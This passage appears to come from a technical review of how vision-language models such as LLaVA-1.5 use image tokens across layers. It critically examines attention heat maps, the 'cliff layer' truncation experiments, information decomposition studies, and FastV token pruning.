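- the mean score of connections from the label words to the final position
- the mean score of all other connections, for comparison

Information flow from the text to the label words was strong in shallow layers and then declined, while flow from the label words to the final position became dominant in deep layers. Lean Wang and colleagues concluded that label words act as anchors, which collect information from the examples in shallow layers and provide it for the model's prediction in deep layers.

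Preventing the label words from attending to the text before them in the first five layers changed the model's outputs considerably, but doing this in the last five layers made almost no difference. In the deep layers, the final position's attention to the label words predicted the model's choice of label well, with an AUC near 0.8 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Visual In-Context Learning for Large Vision-Language Models*, applied the method to models that process images. They took the absolute value for each head separately, an option that Lean Wang and colleagues had tried with similar results. They also added a metric whose formula measures flow from the image to the final position, although their text describes it as flow from the label words to the image. On pictures labeled with emotions, this flow was somewhat important in the early layers and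 weakened with depth.

### Layer profiles for LLaVA-1.5

In *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) used Lean Wang and colleagues' formula to study LLaVA-1.5-7B on two sets of multiple-choice questions about images, ScienceQA and A-OKVQA. Their inputs had 135 question tokens.

They first compared the three groups. The importance of a group G in a layer is the sum of the scores of all connections that start in G, divided by the number of tokens in G:

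S(G) = [sum of I(i,j) over all positions i and all j in G] / number of tokens in G

By this measure, image tokens were about 0.03% as important per token as question tokens. The difference in token counts explains little of this gap. Multiplying by the ratio of image to question tokens (576/135) gives about 0.13% for the whole image compared with the whole question.

Question tokens come after the image, so all the connections that start from them lead to other text positions or back to themselves. Some of these connections may carry information that the question tokens got from the image, but the metric counts it as the question's. Yin and colleagues argue that question tokens receive most of the visual information in the shallow layers. If they are right, 0.03% understates the image's effect on the answers.

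The type of task also favors the text. One example in the supplement to *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs* has a question about what is in a motorcyclist's mouth, the options (A) a toothpick, (B) food, (C) a popsicle stick and (D) a cigarette, and an instruction to output a letter. Even a model that correctly identifies the cigarette needs the question tokens to match it to "D".

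Two more metrics measure connections from image tokens. One sums the scores of their connections to other image tokens, and the other is meant to sum the scores of their connections to question tokens. Yin and colleagues divide both sums by the number of image tokens. The flow from image to question was much stronger than the flow within the image in layers 1 to 3, but weaker in layers 8 to 16. Yin and colleagues call layers 8 to 16 "deeper layers", although these are in the first half of a 32-layer model. The supplement reports the same shift for the 13B version.

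The printed formula for the flow from image to question has its indices the wrong way round. Yin and colleagues define I(i,j) as flow from j to i, but then print:

S_vt = [sum of I(i,j) over j in the question and i in the image] / number of image tokens

Under their own definition, the printed formula measures flow from the question to the image. The causal mask in LLaVA-1.5 prevents that flow, so the formula would give exactly zero in every layer, but their plotted curve is well above zero in layers 1 to 3. They probably computed the right quantity, with i in the question and j in the image, and swapped the indices when writing the formula. The indices are in the right order in their description of a later experiment, where they blocked flow from the image to the question.

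The two curves are also hard to compare because they sum different numbers of connections. With the causal mask, there are 576 × 577 / 2 = 166,176 connections within the image, including each token's connection to itself, and 576 × 135 = 77,760 from the image to the question. If every connection had the same score, the flow within the image would be 2.1 times as high. Lean Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing by the number of connections, and they excluded connections from a token to itself. In layers 1 to 3, image-to-question flow is higher despite having fewer connections, so the difference in counts can't explain its lead. In layers 8 to 16, the flow within the image is higher, but some of that lead may come from its larger number of connections.

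That lead is also only relative, because Yin and colleagues report the ratio between the effects of blocking the two flows rather than the effects themselves. They use the ratio because, as they acknowledge in the supplement, disrupting the flow within the image in deeper layers has minimal impact on the model's predictions.

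## What converges and what diverges across the layers

Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues define information flow as how much image, question and system tokens influence the answer. They claim that the flow from the image converges in the shallow layers and diverges in the deep ones, up to the cliff layer. They located the cliff layer by truncation, deleting all the image tokens from a given layer onward.

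In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, the cliff layer depends on the task:

| Task | What the model has to do | Cliff layer |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Answer multiple-choice science questions | 12 |
| TextVQA | Answer questions about text in a picture | 18 |
| POPE | Tell whether an object is in the picture | 22 or 24 |
| Captioning | Describe the picture | About 30 |

The paper has both numbers for POPE, 24 in its discussion of the heat maps and 22 in its discussion of the truncation results.

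Later work has adopted the claim. *Interpreting Social Bias in LVLMs via Information Flow Analysis* (2025), for example, describes it as a finding validated by truncation. But "convergence" can mean several things, and the evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

### Explanations for the cliff

Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues suggest that harder reasoning takes more layers, so the model has to finish with the image sooner. On ScienceQA, their heat maps settle within the first layers on the mushroom or copepod (a small crustacean) that the question mentions, which leaves the later layers for reasoning. On TextVQA and POPE, the maps stay on the relevant region from the first layer until well into the deep layers. On this view, captioning needs little reasoning, so the model can keep using the image almost to the end.

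This explanation fits the order of the four tasks, but others do too. The tasks also differ in question length, answer format and the amount of visual detail the model needs. A caption mentions many objects, so the model may use the image for longer because there is more to get from it. A better test would keep the visual information fixed and change only the reasoning. For the man ironing on the SUV, one could ask "What is the color of the shirt?" and then "Does the color of the shirt have more than five letters?" If the first explanation is right, the cliff should come earlier for the second question.

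They also argue that the pattern comes from the language model, not the projector. They truncated the image in six models with different projectors, including LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL, InternVL and Shikra. Performance at each model's cliff layer was at least as good as with the full image. This is decent evidence that the projector's design isn't responsible, but it doesn't show that the language model is, because all six models were also trained on images paired with text.

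Text-only models can also show an early narrowing and a later widening of attention. Lean Wang and colleagues, whose work on label words Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues cite, found that information gathers on a few tokens in shallow layers. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) measured how widely three open language models spread their attention on 11 tasks. The spread fell sharply in the shallow layers, rose and fell in the middle, and rose again in the deep layers before a final decline.

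Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only models of about 7 billion parameters and that some of their arguments are speculative. They add that LLaVA-CAM may miss interactions among text tokens and that attention scores give a static picture of a process that changes as the model works.

### Three meanings of convergence

The paper uses a number of words for what happens in the deep layers. The flow "diverges", "disperses", "diversifies" or "becomes sparse". The last of these is odd, since sparse attention normally means attention to only a few tokens, which is nearly the opposite of dispersed attention. The wording seems to cover three different claims:

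- **Attention share:** The answer gives a lot of attention to the image in the shallow layers and little in the deep ones. This is what the attention curves show.
- **Concentration:** The heat map is bright on the relevant region in the shallow layers and scattered in the deep ones. This is how the paper describes its LLaVA-CAM maps.
- **Merging:** Information from the image enters the text positions, after which the model no longer needs the image tokens. This is the idea behind the comparison with label words, and it would explain why truncation does no harm.

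A fall in attention share says nothing about concentration. Suppose an image has four tokens, one of which shows the shirt, and the final position gives them these invented attention weights:

| Layer | Shirt | Other three tokens | Attention share | Normalized entropy | Part of image attention on shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 0.15 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 60% | 1.00 | 25% |
| Deep, focused on shirt | 0.07 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 10% | 0.68 | 70% |
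| Deep, focused on background | 0.01 | 0.07, 0.01, 0.01 | 10% | 0.68 | 10% |

The flow appears to diverge in the attention curve but converge in the heat maps. The attention share drops from 60% in the shallow layer to 10% in the deep layer that focuses on the shirt, while the heat map goes from completely even to concentrated on the shirt.

The paper has no numerical measure of concentration, only example maps. The normalized entropy in the table would be a simple one. *LoopVL* (2026) applies it to attention weights. If a(i) is the weight of image token i and N is the number of image tokens, then:

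p(i) = a(i) / [a(1) + a(2) + … + a(N)]

E = −[p(1) log p(1) + p(2) log p(2) + … + p(N) log p(N)] / log N

E is 1 if attention is spread evenly over the whole image and 0 if all of it goes to one token. The first formula removes the attention share, so E depends only on how attention is distributed within the image.

The same formula works for LLaVA-CAM maps if a(i) is the map's value at token i. Dividing a map by its maximum doesn't change its entropy, so it could be calculated from the existing maps. The finished 2-by-2 map in the previous section, with values of 1, 0, 0.08 and 0.33, has an entropy of 0.54. But entropy, like the maps themselves, can't show how much the image matters.

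Entropy also doesn't show whether the map focuses on the right thing. The two deep layers in the table have the same entropy, although one focuses on the shirt and the other on the background. Measuring the second meaning properly requires both the entropy and the share of image attention that falls on the relevant region.

The measured entropy also depends on whether the heads are averaged before or after it is computed. If one head attends only to the first of four tokens and another only to the second, each head has an entropy of 0, but their averaged map has an entropy of 0.5. *LoopVL* computes the entropy of each head first and then averages, so that narrow heads are not mistaken for one broad head.

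Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bits, Not Boxes*, show that the separation between attention share and distribution is exact. They compare a head's attention for a specific question with its attention for a generic request to describe the image. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and treat all text tokens as a single outcome. The difference then splits into two terms:

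total difference = difference in attention share + m × difference in distribution within the image

Here m is the image's attention share for the specific question. They call the terms "whether to look" and "where to look".

The same identity holds for two layers. Between the shallow layer in the table and either deep one, the total difference is 0.86 bits, and more than 90% of it comes from the deep layer's lower attention share. The change in distribution is substantial, but it contributes little to the total because m is only 0.10. A measure that mixes the two terms would mostly reflect the fall in share.

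### Heat maps in the deep layers

Several studies have measured whether attention within the image concentrates or scatters with depth, and they mostly find that it concentrates.

In *Focusing by Contrastive Attention*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) computed the entropy of image attention in Qwen2.5-VL-3B on TextVQA questions and found that it fell steadily from the first layers to the last. They describe this as a move from scanning the whole image in shallow layers to "focused convergence" in deep ones, which is the reverse of what Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues report. A falling share of attention to the image could produce the same decline if the weights weren't rescaled to add up to 1 over the image. Their printed formula doesn't include this rescaling, but they must have done it, because the average entropies they report, between 5.1 and 6.8, would be impossible if the image had only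 a few percent of the attention.

These entropies aren't normalized by log N, so a value of 5.1 corresponds to attention spread evenly over about 160 tokens, and 6.8 to about 900. Accuracy was around 76% at the low end of this entropy range and 65% at the high end. The differences between pictures also grew with depth. When the target was clear, the deep layers focused narrowly on it, but in cluttered scenes, such as shelves of colorful bottles, attention stayed dispersed through all the layers. A few example maps could therefore show either pattern, depending on the pictures.

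Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, studied LLaVA-1.5, the main model in the original paper. In 1,000 TextVQA samples, they marked by hand the region needed for the answer and irrelevant regions that attracted a lot of attention. Attention to the relevant region rose gradually over the 32 layers, while attention to the irrelevant regions stayed high throughout.

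One example is a photograph of an airplane with the question "What type of plane is this?", where the clue is a logo reading "LAPE". Attention is almost uniform in the first layer. It then concentrates on the logo, peaking there near layer 20, while a patch on the tail stays bright in every layer. A map like this could look scattered even as the model attends increasingly to the right place.

Zhining Liu and colleagues found the same tendency on a dataset in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. Deep layers attended more to the evidence than to the rest of the image. They did so even when the answer was wrong, so attention to the evidence in a deep layer doesn't mean that the model used it well.

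Attention can also concentrate for reasons unrelated to the question. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Fu and colleagues found that the average attention map peaked at the top-left image token for 89% of their test questions. The peak landed on the relevant object only 9.7% of the time, whereas a random token would have landed on it 19.3% of the time. *Seeing Clearly by Layer Two* (2024) reports that attention sinks are dense in the shallow layers and sparse in the deep layers of LLaVA-1.5, InternVL, Shikra and several other models, with a smaller contrast in MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL. On an attention plot, a shallow layer full of sinks would look as if information were converging there, whatever the user had asked.

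Fu and colleagues identify the layers whose maps respond to the question by scoring each layer. They take the "where to look" term, subtract its value for a plain gray image, and average the result over unlabeled questions. Across a model's layers, this score correlated with how well each layer's map located the object, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.92. The best layers differed between models, so no fixed rule about shallow or deep layers would have found them.

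These studies don't directly contradict the LLaVA-CAM maps, because they measured attention and LLaVA-CAM uses gradients. Attention can concentrate on the shirt in layer 25 even when the answer no longer depends on what the model copies from there. If the gradients at the image positions are close to zero by then, dividing the map by its maximum would amplify the small irregularities that remain and could well make the map look scattered. The scatter would then reflect the image's weak influence, which is roughly how Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues interpret it. Publishing the entropy and maximum of each map would show whether this happens.

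### Decomposing the information

Whether visual information merges into the text is a question about what the hidden states contain, and attention scores can't answer it. Two studies from 2026 use partial information decomposition, a method that takes two sources of evidence about an outcome and divides what they reveal about it into four parts:

- **vision-only** information, which only the image provides
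- **language-only** information, which only the text provides
- **shared** information, which either source provides by itself
- **combined** information, which is available only from both together (the technical term is synergy)

Suppose a multiple-choice question includes a map with either Massachusetts or Vermont highlighted, with equal probability. The options are "Massachusetts" and "Vermont", in random order, and the outcome is the correct letter, A or B. The map alone doesn't determine the letter, because the order of the options is unknown, and neither does the text alone. Together they do, so they provide one bit of information about the answer, all of which comes from combining them.

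If every question instead asked for the color of a car and also stated it, the photograph or the text alone would be enough to answer, so the information would be shared.

The results depend heavily on what a study chooses as its two sources.

#### Hidden states as sources

In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) used two sources from the model's hidden states at each layer, the average over the image tokens and the average over the question tokens. They analyzed LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B on six kinds of question from GQA, a dataset about objects, attributes and relations in photographs. Each kind had at least 900 questions, all of which the models had answered correctly.

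Vision-only information peaked at layer 0 or 1 and then declined. Language-only information rose slightly, dipped around layer 13 and rose sharply from about layer 19. At the end of the network, it made up 82% of the total, compared with about 6% for vision-only information. The two models' curves had almost the same shape, with average correlations above 0.92 for each of the four parts.

The mix of information differed considerably between tasks. When the model had to choose an object's category, language-only information made up 48% of the final total and shared information 24%. When it had to name an attribute, language-only information made up 97%.

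Wu and colleagues interpret this as visual evidence turning into language. This reading is possible because "language-only" means information found only at the question positions, wherever it originally came from. If the token for "shirt" has taken in the color yellow from the image, the color counts as part of the question's information.

This interpretation doesn't fully explain why the language-only part grows, though. Attention copies information without removing it from the source, so if the question tokens only copied "yellow" from the image tokens, both would hold it and the shared part should grow instead. More likely, the question positions come to hold the answer to this particular question, which the image positions never had. In LLaVA, image tokens can't attend to a question that comes after them, so they may represent the shirt, the car and the street without representing which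 of these the user asked about.

The results of a blocking experiment also fit poorly with the idea that the language-only part consists mainly of information that question tokens took from the image. Wu and colleagues prevented the question tokens of LLaVA-1.6-7B from attending to the image in all 32 layers. The language-only part should then have shrunk, but it grew from 21.5 to 23.1 bits for questions about spatial relations and from 28.0 to 30.6 bits for naming attributes. Wu and colleagues regard the growth as compensation, in which the model makes up for the blocked path less efficiently. It could also mean that much of the language-only part never came from the image.

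The direction of the curves is probably more reliable than their heights, and the paper says its absolute values need caution. The final totals for LLaVA-1.5 average 22 bits, which would require at least four million possible answers if the outcome is discrete. The paper describes it as discrete in one place and as a continuous score in another, which would allow larger values. Its formula for shared information takes the smaller of what the two sources reveal, so either the vision-only or the language-only part must be zero, yet both are above zero in five of the six tasks. The abstract puts combined information below 2%, but the paper's final-layer values give 5.7% on average and 11% for choosing a category.

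#### Inputs as sources

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, examined what the image and text embeddings that enter the language model reveal about the model's own choice among the options in a multiple-choice question. "Language-only" therefore means what the text reveals without the image, which is quite different from its meaning in Wu and colleagues' study. To estimate what each input reveals by itself, they replaced the other with random noise of a similar scale.

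The layer-by-layer analysis used the logit lens to see which option the model would have chosen at each layer. Combined information emerged and peaked in the middle-to-late layers, often dipped near the end, and then jumped at the last layer. Language-only information built up until the second-to-last layer and then dropped. LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B followed this pattern. InternVL3-2B did not show the final drop in language-only information.

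The disagreement with Wu and colleagues about combined information comes mostly from different definitions. Answering the question about the shirt requires both the photograph and the text, so Xiu and colleagues would count "Yellow" as combined information. Wu and colleagues would count it as language-only, because once a question token carries the color derived from the image, the question positions are enough to predict the answer. Both results are compatible with visual information merging into the text.

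Combined information seems to track how much a model uses the image. Across 26 models, those with more of it lost more accuracy when Xiu and colleagues removed the image, with a rank correlation of 0.81 on MMBench, a general benchmark, and 0.74 on POPE. But a model can use the image without producing any combined information. Given a real map of Massachusetts, Qwen2.5-VL produced a lot of it. Gemma 3 leaned toward "Vermont" from the text alone and corrected itself when it had the image, but the method assigned no combined information to this correction. Xiu and colleagues note that their measurements are correlational and cover only questions with a fixed set of options.

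During LLaVA-1.5's training, combined information stayed negligible while only the projector was being trained, and rose once the language model was trained as well. This supports the view that the language model matters more than the projector. But it counts against the stronger suggestion that the pattern is simply inherited from a language model trained on text, since the model had to learn to combine image and text.

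#### Timing of the merger

The two studies agree with Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues that the late layers work mostly with information outside the image tokens. Their results fit less well with convergence in the shallow layers. The language-only surge begins around layer 19 of 32, after the reported cliff for ScienceQA and at about the cliff for TextVQA. Combined information peaks in the middle-to-late layers. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues, 2026) also cites several studies, including one by Kaduri and colleagues, that found the middle layers critical for interaction between image and text.

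The late timing may be partly due to the methods. Xiu and colleagues' analysis detects an answer only when the output matrix can translate the hidden state into an option. If the model combines image and question in layer 8 but stores the result in some other form until layer 20, the analysis will not detect it until layer 20. Xiu and colleagues had to leave out Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B because the translation gave nothing meaningful in those models' intermediate layers.

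Some papers also use "convergence" to mean that image tokens come to resemble word vectors, which is different from information moving to the text positions. This kind of convergence is strongest in the deep layers, where the original claim has divergence. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) describes a common belief that image tokens align with text from the middle to the late layers, and adds evidence that they are partly aligned when they enter the language model. In a model that Suharitdamrong and colleagues trained for the purpose, image tokens changed most in the later layers and text tokens in the early ones.

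### Fusion layers and the second look at the image

Song and colleagues also looked for the layers where models combine image and text. They zeroed the image-token features in one layer at a time and measured the accuracy of seven models on six question-answering benchmarks. Accuracy dropped sharply at a few layers, which they call fusion layers. After about layer 18 to 20, it was mostly stable. This agrees well with the sharp change at layer 18 that Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues report for TextVQA, one of the six benchmarks.

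But in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InstructBLIP and ViP-LLaVA, accuracy dropped again at a deep layer (layer 29 in LLaVA-1.5). Song and colleagues call this a "review" layer and compare it to glancing back at a picture before making a decision. As further evidence, they measured how far each layer's attention map is from the final layer's, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, the distance declined with depth and then rose again at layer 29. In Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, which showed no review layer, the distance stayed small after layer 24.

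The drop at layer 29 is hard to explain as the model using the image tokens a second time. Hidden states pass from each layer to the next, so if the zeros replace the image tokens' states at layer 25, their original states are also missing at layer 29. Zeroing at layer 25 should then reduce accuracy at least as much as zeroing at layer 29, but it left accuracy stable. The same argument applies to isolated drops among the earlier layers.

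One possible reason is that a zeroed token, unlike a deleted one, still receives attention. A hidden state of zeros gives a key of zeros, and so an attention score of 0, whose exponential is 1. Suppose that in some head the 576 image tokens normally have scores of −6, and the exponentials for all other tokens add up to 40. The image's attention share is then about 3%. With zeroed states, the image tokens add 576 to the denominator and their share rises to 94%. Their values are also zero, so what the head copies from the text shrinks to about a fifteenth of its normal size. This loss of text information could lower accuracy.

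This side effect would be strongest in the layer where the zeroing happens, because the attention step there immediately adds new content to the zeroed positions. It could therefore produce a drop at layer 29 and none at layer 25. Nobody seems to have checked this, but deleting the tokens, or blocking attention to them in layer 29 alone, would show whether it does. If the zeros apply to only one layer and the original states return afterward, the argument about layer 25 no longer holds, but the side effect remains.

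Layer 29 also differs from the "retrospective layer" of Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues, which is layer 32, the last one. The jump in combined information that Xiu and colleagues found at the last layer does not necessarily support Zhang's choice of layer. The hidden state takes the form that the output matrix decodes only at the last layer, so information that arrived much earlier could become readable only there.

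The truncation experiments are stronger evidence against the idea. When Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues delete the image tokens from layer 12 onward, layer 32 can't attend to the image, yet LLaVA-1.5 does just as well on ScienceQA. It also does just as well on POPE when they delete the tokens after layer 22 or 24, and on captioning when they delete them after about layer 30. The model may attend to the image again in its last layer, but its performance on these tasks doesn't depend on doing so.

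## What removing image tokens after a given layer shows

Attention curves and heat maps can only suggest that the deep layers have no use for the image. To test this, Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues truncated the image at different layers and had the remaining layers finish with the text tokens alone. These are their results in percent, with the intact model's score first and the score with truncation at the cliff layer second:

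| Model | POPE | ScienceQA | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 84.70 → 85.51 | 65.00 → 66.48 | 59.34 → 60.02 |
| Qwen-VL | 80.81 → 81.13 | 67.12 → 67.67 | 60.60 → 60.73 |
| InstructBLIP | 84.85 → 85.44 | 60.50 → 60.50 | 50.10 → 50.62 |
| Shikra | 75.41 → 76.34 | 45.80 → 46.70 | not reported |
| InternVL | 94.01 → 94.58 | 66.20 → 66.85 | 57.00 → 58.18 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 86.50 → 86.99 (F1 score) | 70.11 → 70.74 | 64.90 → 65.23 |

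In their captions, four of the five models with results mentioned objects that weren't in the picture as often as before, and InstructBLIP did so less often.

The paper argues that because accuracy survives the removal of the image tokens after a certain layer, those tokens contribute nothing beyond it. From this it concludes that the maps correctly show the flow from the image converging early and dispersing later. Each step of this argument has problems.

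### Picking the layer with the best score

Across all models and metrics, the paper reports 27 comparisons. Truncation improved the score in 21 and left it unchanged in six. If deleting the image tokens had no effect, we would expect a few small losses among the small gains. Either truncation helps, or the reported layer is the one that happened to score best. The second explanation is a serious possibility because Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues describe neither separate data nor a numerical rule for choosing the layer.

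If truncation at any given layer changed 100 answers on a 2,000-question test, each as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, the score at one layer would typically move by about 10 questions, or 0.5 points. The best of 20 independent layers would show a gain of about 0.9 points by luck. Neighboring layers give similar answers, so the real figure would be lower, but luck could still explain most of gains like the 0.81 points on POPE and 0.68 on TextVQA. The 1.48-point gain on ScienceQA is harder to attribute to luck.

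Truncation could also help by removing distractions. In *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, Juncheng Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the least informative 75% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens at layer 10 of 32. This raised the model's score by 27.8% on MME, a benchmark with 14 kinds of yes/no questions. But they measured how informative each token was by how much it raised the probability of the correct answer. Selecting tokens this way is almost guaranteed to improve the score, so the result doesn't show that deleting all the image tokens helps.

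The argument holds as long as truncation doesn't lower scores, and there is better evidence for that than for the gains. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference*, removed all the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B at the same layer, layer 16, on six benchmarks. On the five benchmarks scored in percent, no score changed by more than 0.7 points, and one went down slightly. They also have a method for choosing the layer without using correct answers. It uses 20 examples to find the first layer at which truncation leaves the model's output probabilities almost unchanged. For ScienceQA, this was layer 15. Truncating at layer 12, where Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues report their gain, lowered the score by 0.6 points.

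A model's total score can stay nearly the same while its scores on subtasks change. In the same experiment at layer 16, LLaVA-1.5-7B's total on MME rose from 1866 to 1872, but its score fell by 10 points on questions about computer code and rose by almost 9 on commonsense reasoning. These subtasks are small, so noise may account for much of the changes.

### Information already in the text

If LLaVA-1.5 still answers correctly without image tokens after layer 16, the image information it needs must be in other tokens by then. The system tokens can't hold this information because they come before the image. It could be in the question tokens, the final position, or any answer tokens the model has already generated.

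Lin and colleagues checked this with a blank picture. They compared four runs of LLaVA-1.5-7B on MME:

| Layers 1 to 16 | Layers 17 to 32 | MME score |
|---|---|---|
| Real image | Real image | 1866 |
| No image | No image | 971 |
| White image | No image tokens | 845 |
| Real image | No image tokens | 1872 |

In the last two runs, the second half of the network has no image tokens, so the difference of about 1,000 points must come from what the text positions picked up in the first half. Lin and colleagues call this information migration.

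The model's 971 points without an image are about what guessing would give, although the paper takes them as a sign that the model can answer some questions from the text. MME has two questions about each image, and the score for each subtask is the percentage of correct answers plus the percentage of images with both answers correct. Guessing therefore gives 50 + 25 = 75 points per subtask, or 1,050 in total. This makes the control more convincing, because nearly all of the model's score above chance depended on the image.

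The model can do without the image tokens after layer 16 because text positions already carry information from the image. That information still determines the answer in the second half of the network, but an attention curve or heat map that covers only the image positions would not show it.

The model still needs the text tokens, by contrast, in the deep layers. When Lin and colleagues removed the same number of tokens at random from the whole input, which also removed most of the text, the MME score fell to 139. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on A-OKVQA similarly dropped from 78.5% to 56.5% when Chen and colleagues used FastV to discard question tokens instead of image tokens.

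Truncation also can't show that a model ignores the image tokens when they are present. If both the image tokens and the token for "shirt" encode the color yellow, the model may normally read the color from the image tokens and use the "shirt" token only when the image tokens are removed.

An experiment in *VisiPruner* (2025) suggests that interventions can have side effects. Discarding the image tokens from layer 26 onward changed a model's accuracy on GQA only from 61.95% to 61.91%, but accuracy fell further, to 61.40%, when the tokens skipped only layer 26 and returned afterward. The paper's explanation is that visual information is already in the text by then and becomes noise in later layers. Alternatively, the later layers may work poorly with image tokens whose hidden states have missed an update.

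### Benchmarks that barely need the image

In an appendix, Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues report that a model still reached 47.5% accuracy with all image tokens removed from layer 1 onward. They don't name the dataset, but their example, "What is the capital of Nebraska?", is typical of ScienceQA, where the picture might be a map that a model with some knowledge of geography doesn't need. If the figure is for ScienceQA, LLaVA-1.5 would keep nearly three quarters of its 65% accuracy without image tokens, though some of its answers would be correct by chance.

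Juncheng Wu and colleagues' results show how much benchmarks differ in this respect. To compare with their own method, they ran Lin and colleagues' method on LLaVA-1.5-7B with early removal. They report the average number of image tokens per layer, which can be used to calculate the layer at which the tokens were removed. For instance, an average of 192 means that all 576 tokens were present for a third of the 32 layers.

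| Image tokens present in | ScienceQA | TextVQA | GQA | POPE | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 layers | 69.5 | 58.3 | 62.0 | 85.9 | 1862 |
| About the first 11 | 67.6 | 48.1 | 46.3 | 51.3 | 1533 |
| About the first 4 | 65.2 | 43.0 | 38.9 | 25.2 | 953 |

With the image present in only about four layers, the model lost 4.3 points on ScienceQA but 60.7 on POPE. ScienceQA's early cliff may therefore occur simply because its questions depend less on the image. Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues suggest a more complicated explanation, that harder reasoning requires the model to finish with the image sooner.

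Suppose a model collects visual information at the same rate on two tasks, but removing the image entirely lowers its score by 5 points on the first task and 40 on the second. Suppose also that the drop in score is proportional to the information the model has not yet collected when the image tokens are removed, and that a researcher places the cliff where the drop falls below 1 point. The model then reaches the cliff after collecting 80% of the information on the first task and 97.5% on the second. The cliff comes later on the task that depends more on the image, even though the model processes both images in the same way.

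To remove this effect, one could divide the loss at each layer by the loss without any image. The cliff would then be the layer by which the model has gained, say, 95% of the benefit it gets from the image. This only requires running the model once on each benchmark without the images.

### Predicting the cliff from the maps

Even if image tokens contribute nothing after a certain layer, that doesn't show the attention maps were right. We would also want to know whether the maps could have predicted which layer it was.

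Based on the attention curve, one would expect that image tokens could be removed after about layer 3 without a large drop in performance. But removing them as late as about layer 11 lowered the POPE score in the table above from 85.9 to 51.3.

Truncation stops both the answer and the question tokens from attending to the image, but the curve covers only attention from the answer. The image's share of that attention is under 2% at these depths, and this small share may carry the information the answer needs. But the question tokens may instead be collecting most of the information in these layers, in which case the curve would be low because it leaves out their attention to the image.

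The curve may be just as misleading in the first few layers, where the image's share is high. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* describes an experiment in which image tokens entered the model after the shallow layers. Skipping the first six layers preserved or slightly improved general performance, and skipping the first five to seven improved accuracy on tasks that depend heavily on vision. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the essential convergence happens in the shallow layers.

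The heat maps do somewhat better, since they scatter earlier on ScienceQA than on TextVQA and POPE, which matches the order of the cliffs. But Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues cite the truncation plot for the layer numbers when they discuss the heat maps, so the agreement isn't independent evidence. A fair test would be to choose a layer from the maps alone and record it before removing the image tokens.

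It is also uncertain which benchmark's cliff comes first. Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues put the cliff at layer 18 for TextVQA and at 22 or 24 for POPE. Juncheng Wu and colleagues found the reverse order in the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, which could lose all its image tokens without harm at about layer 15 on POPE and ScienceQA but only at about layer 24 on TextVQA. Lin and colleagues also saw no loss on POPE when they removed the image tokens at layer 16. If accuracy on POPE is flat from layer 16 onward, a researcher who picks the layer with the best score could easily land on 22 or 24 by chance.

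For TextVQA, the difference may lie in the prompt. Many evaluations give the model a list of words that text-recognition software has found in the picture, so the model can sometimes read the answer off the list. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy of 59.34% in the truncation study is typical of such prompts. Its accuracy was below 40% in the experiment that found the cliff at layer 24, probably because it had to read the text in the picture without the list.

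### FastV and the bottom of the picture

The FastV method of Chen and colleagues is less drastic than truncation because it discards only the image tokens that receive the least attention at a chosen layer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, discarding half of the image tokens after layer 2 reduced the average score on four benchmarks from 69.8 to 69.7. Discarding 75% reduced it to 67.1, and discarding 90% reduced it to 55.2.

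The losses were mostly in captioning. Removing 90% of the image tokens lowered the score on one captioning benchmark from 99.8 to 72.1 and on another from 67.9 to 43.7. Accuracy on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, barely changed, going from 34.8% to 35.0%, so MMMU results are weak evidence about how the model uses images.

These results also don't show that attention picks out the right tokens. When Chen and colleagues discarded a random half of the image tokens instead, scores were only 0.2 to 1.7 points lower than with FastV's ranking. An image's 576 tokens are so redundant that almost any half is enough for these tasks.

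Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Feather the Throttle*, found tasks for which it won't do. They applied FastV after layer 3 to a model built on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and tested it on 12 benchmarks. Discarding 75% of the image tokens led to these relative drops in performance:

| Task | Drop |
|---|---|
| Spatial relations (VSR) | 0.1% |
| Science diagrams (AI2D) | 3.5% |
| Counting (TallyQA) | 3.7% |
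| Presence of objects (POPE) | 4.8% |
| General questions (VizWiz, GQA, VQAv2) | 5.1% to 7.9% |
| Reading text (TextVQA) | 42.0% |
| Localization (four benchmarks) | 86.0% to 91.0% |

Performance on the localization tasks, in which the model has to find the object that a phrase describes, fell roughly linearly to zero as the share of discarded tokens grew. On TextVQA, Endo and colleagues found a much larger drop than earlier studies did because they left out the list of recognized words.

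FastV kept the wrong image tokens. Whatever the question was, the tokens it kept were on average 80.7% of the way down the picture. If the right ones were kept, a model could probably locate a cup without most of the tokens for the wall behind it.

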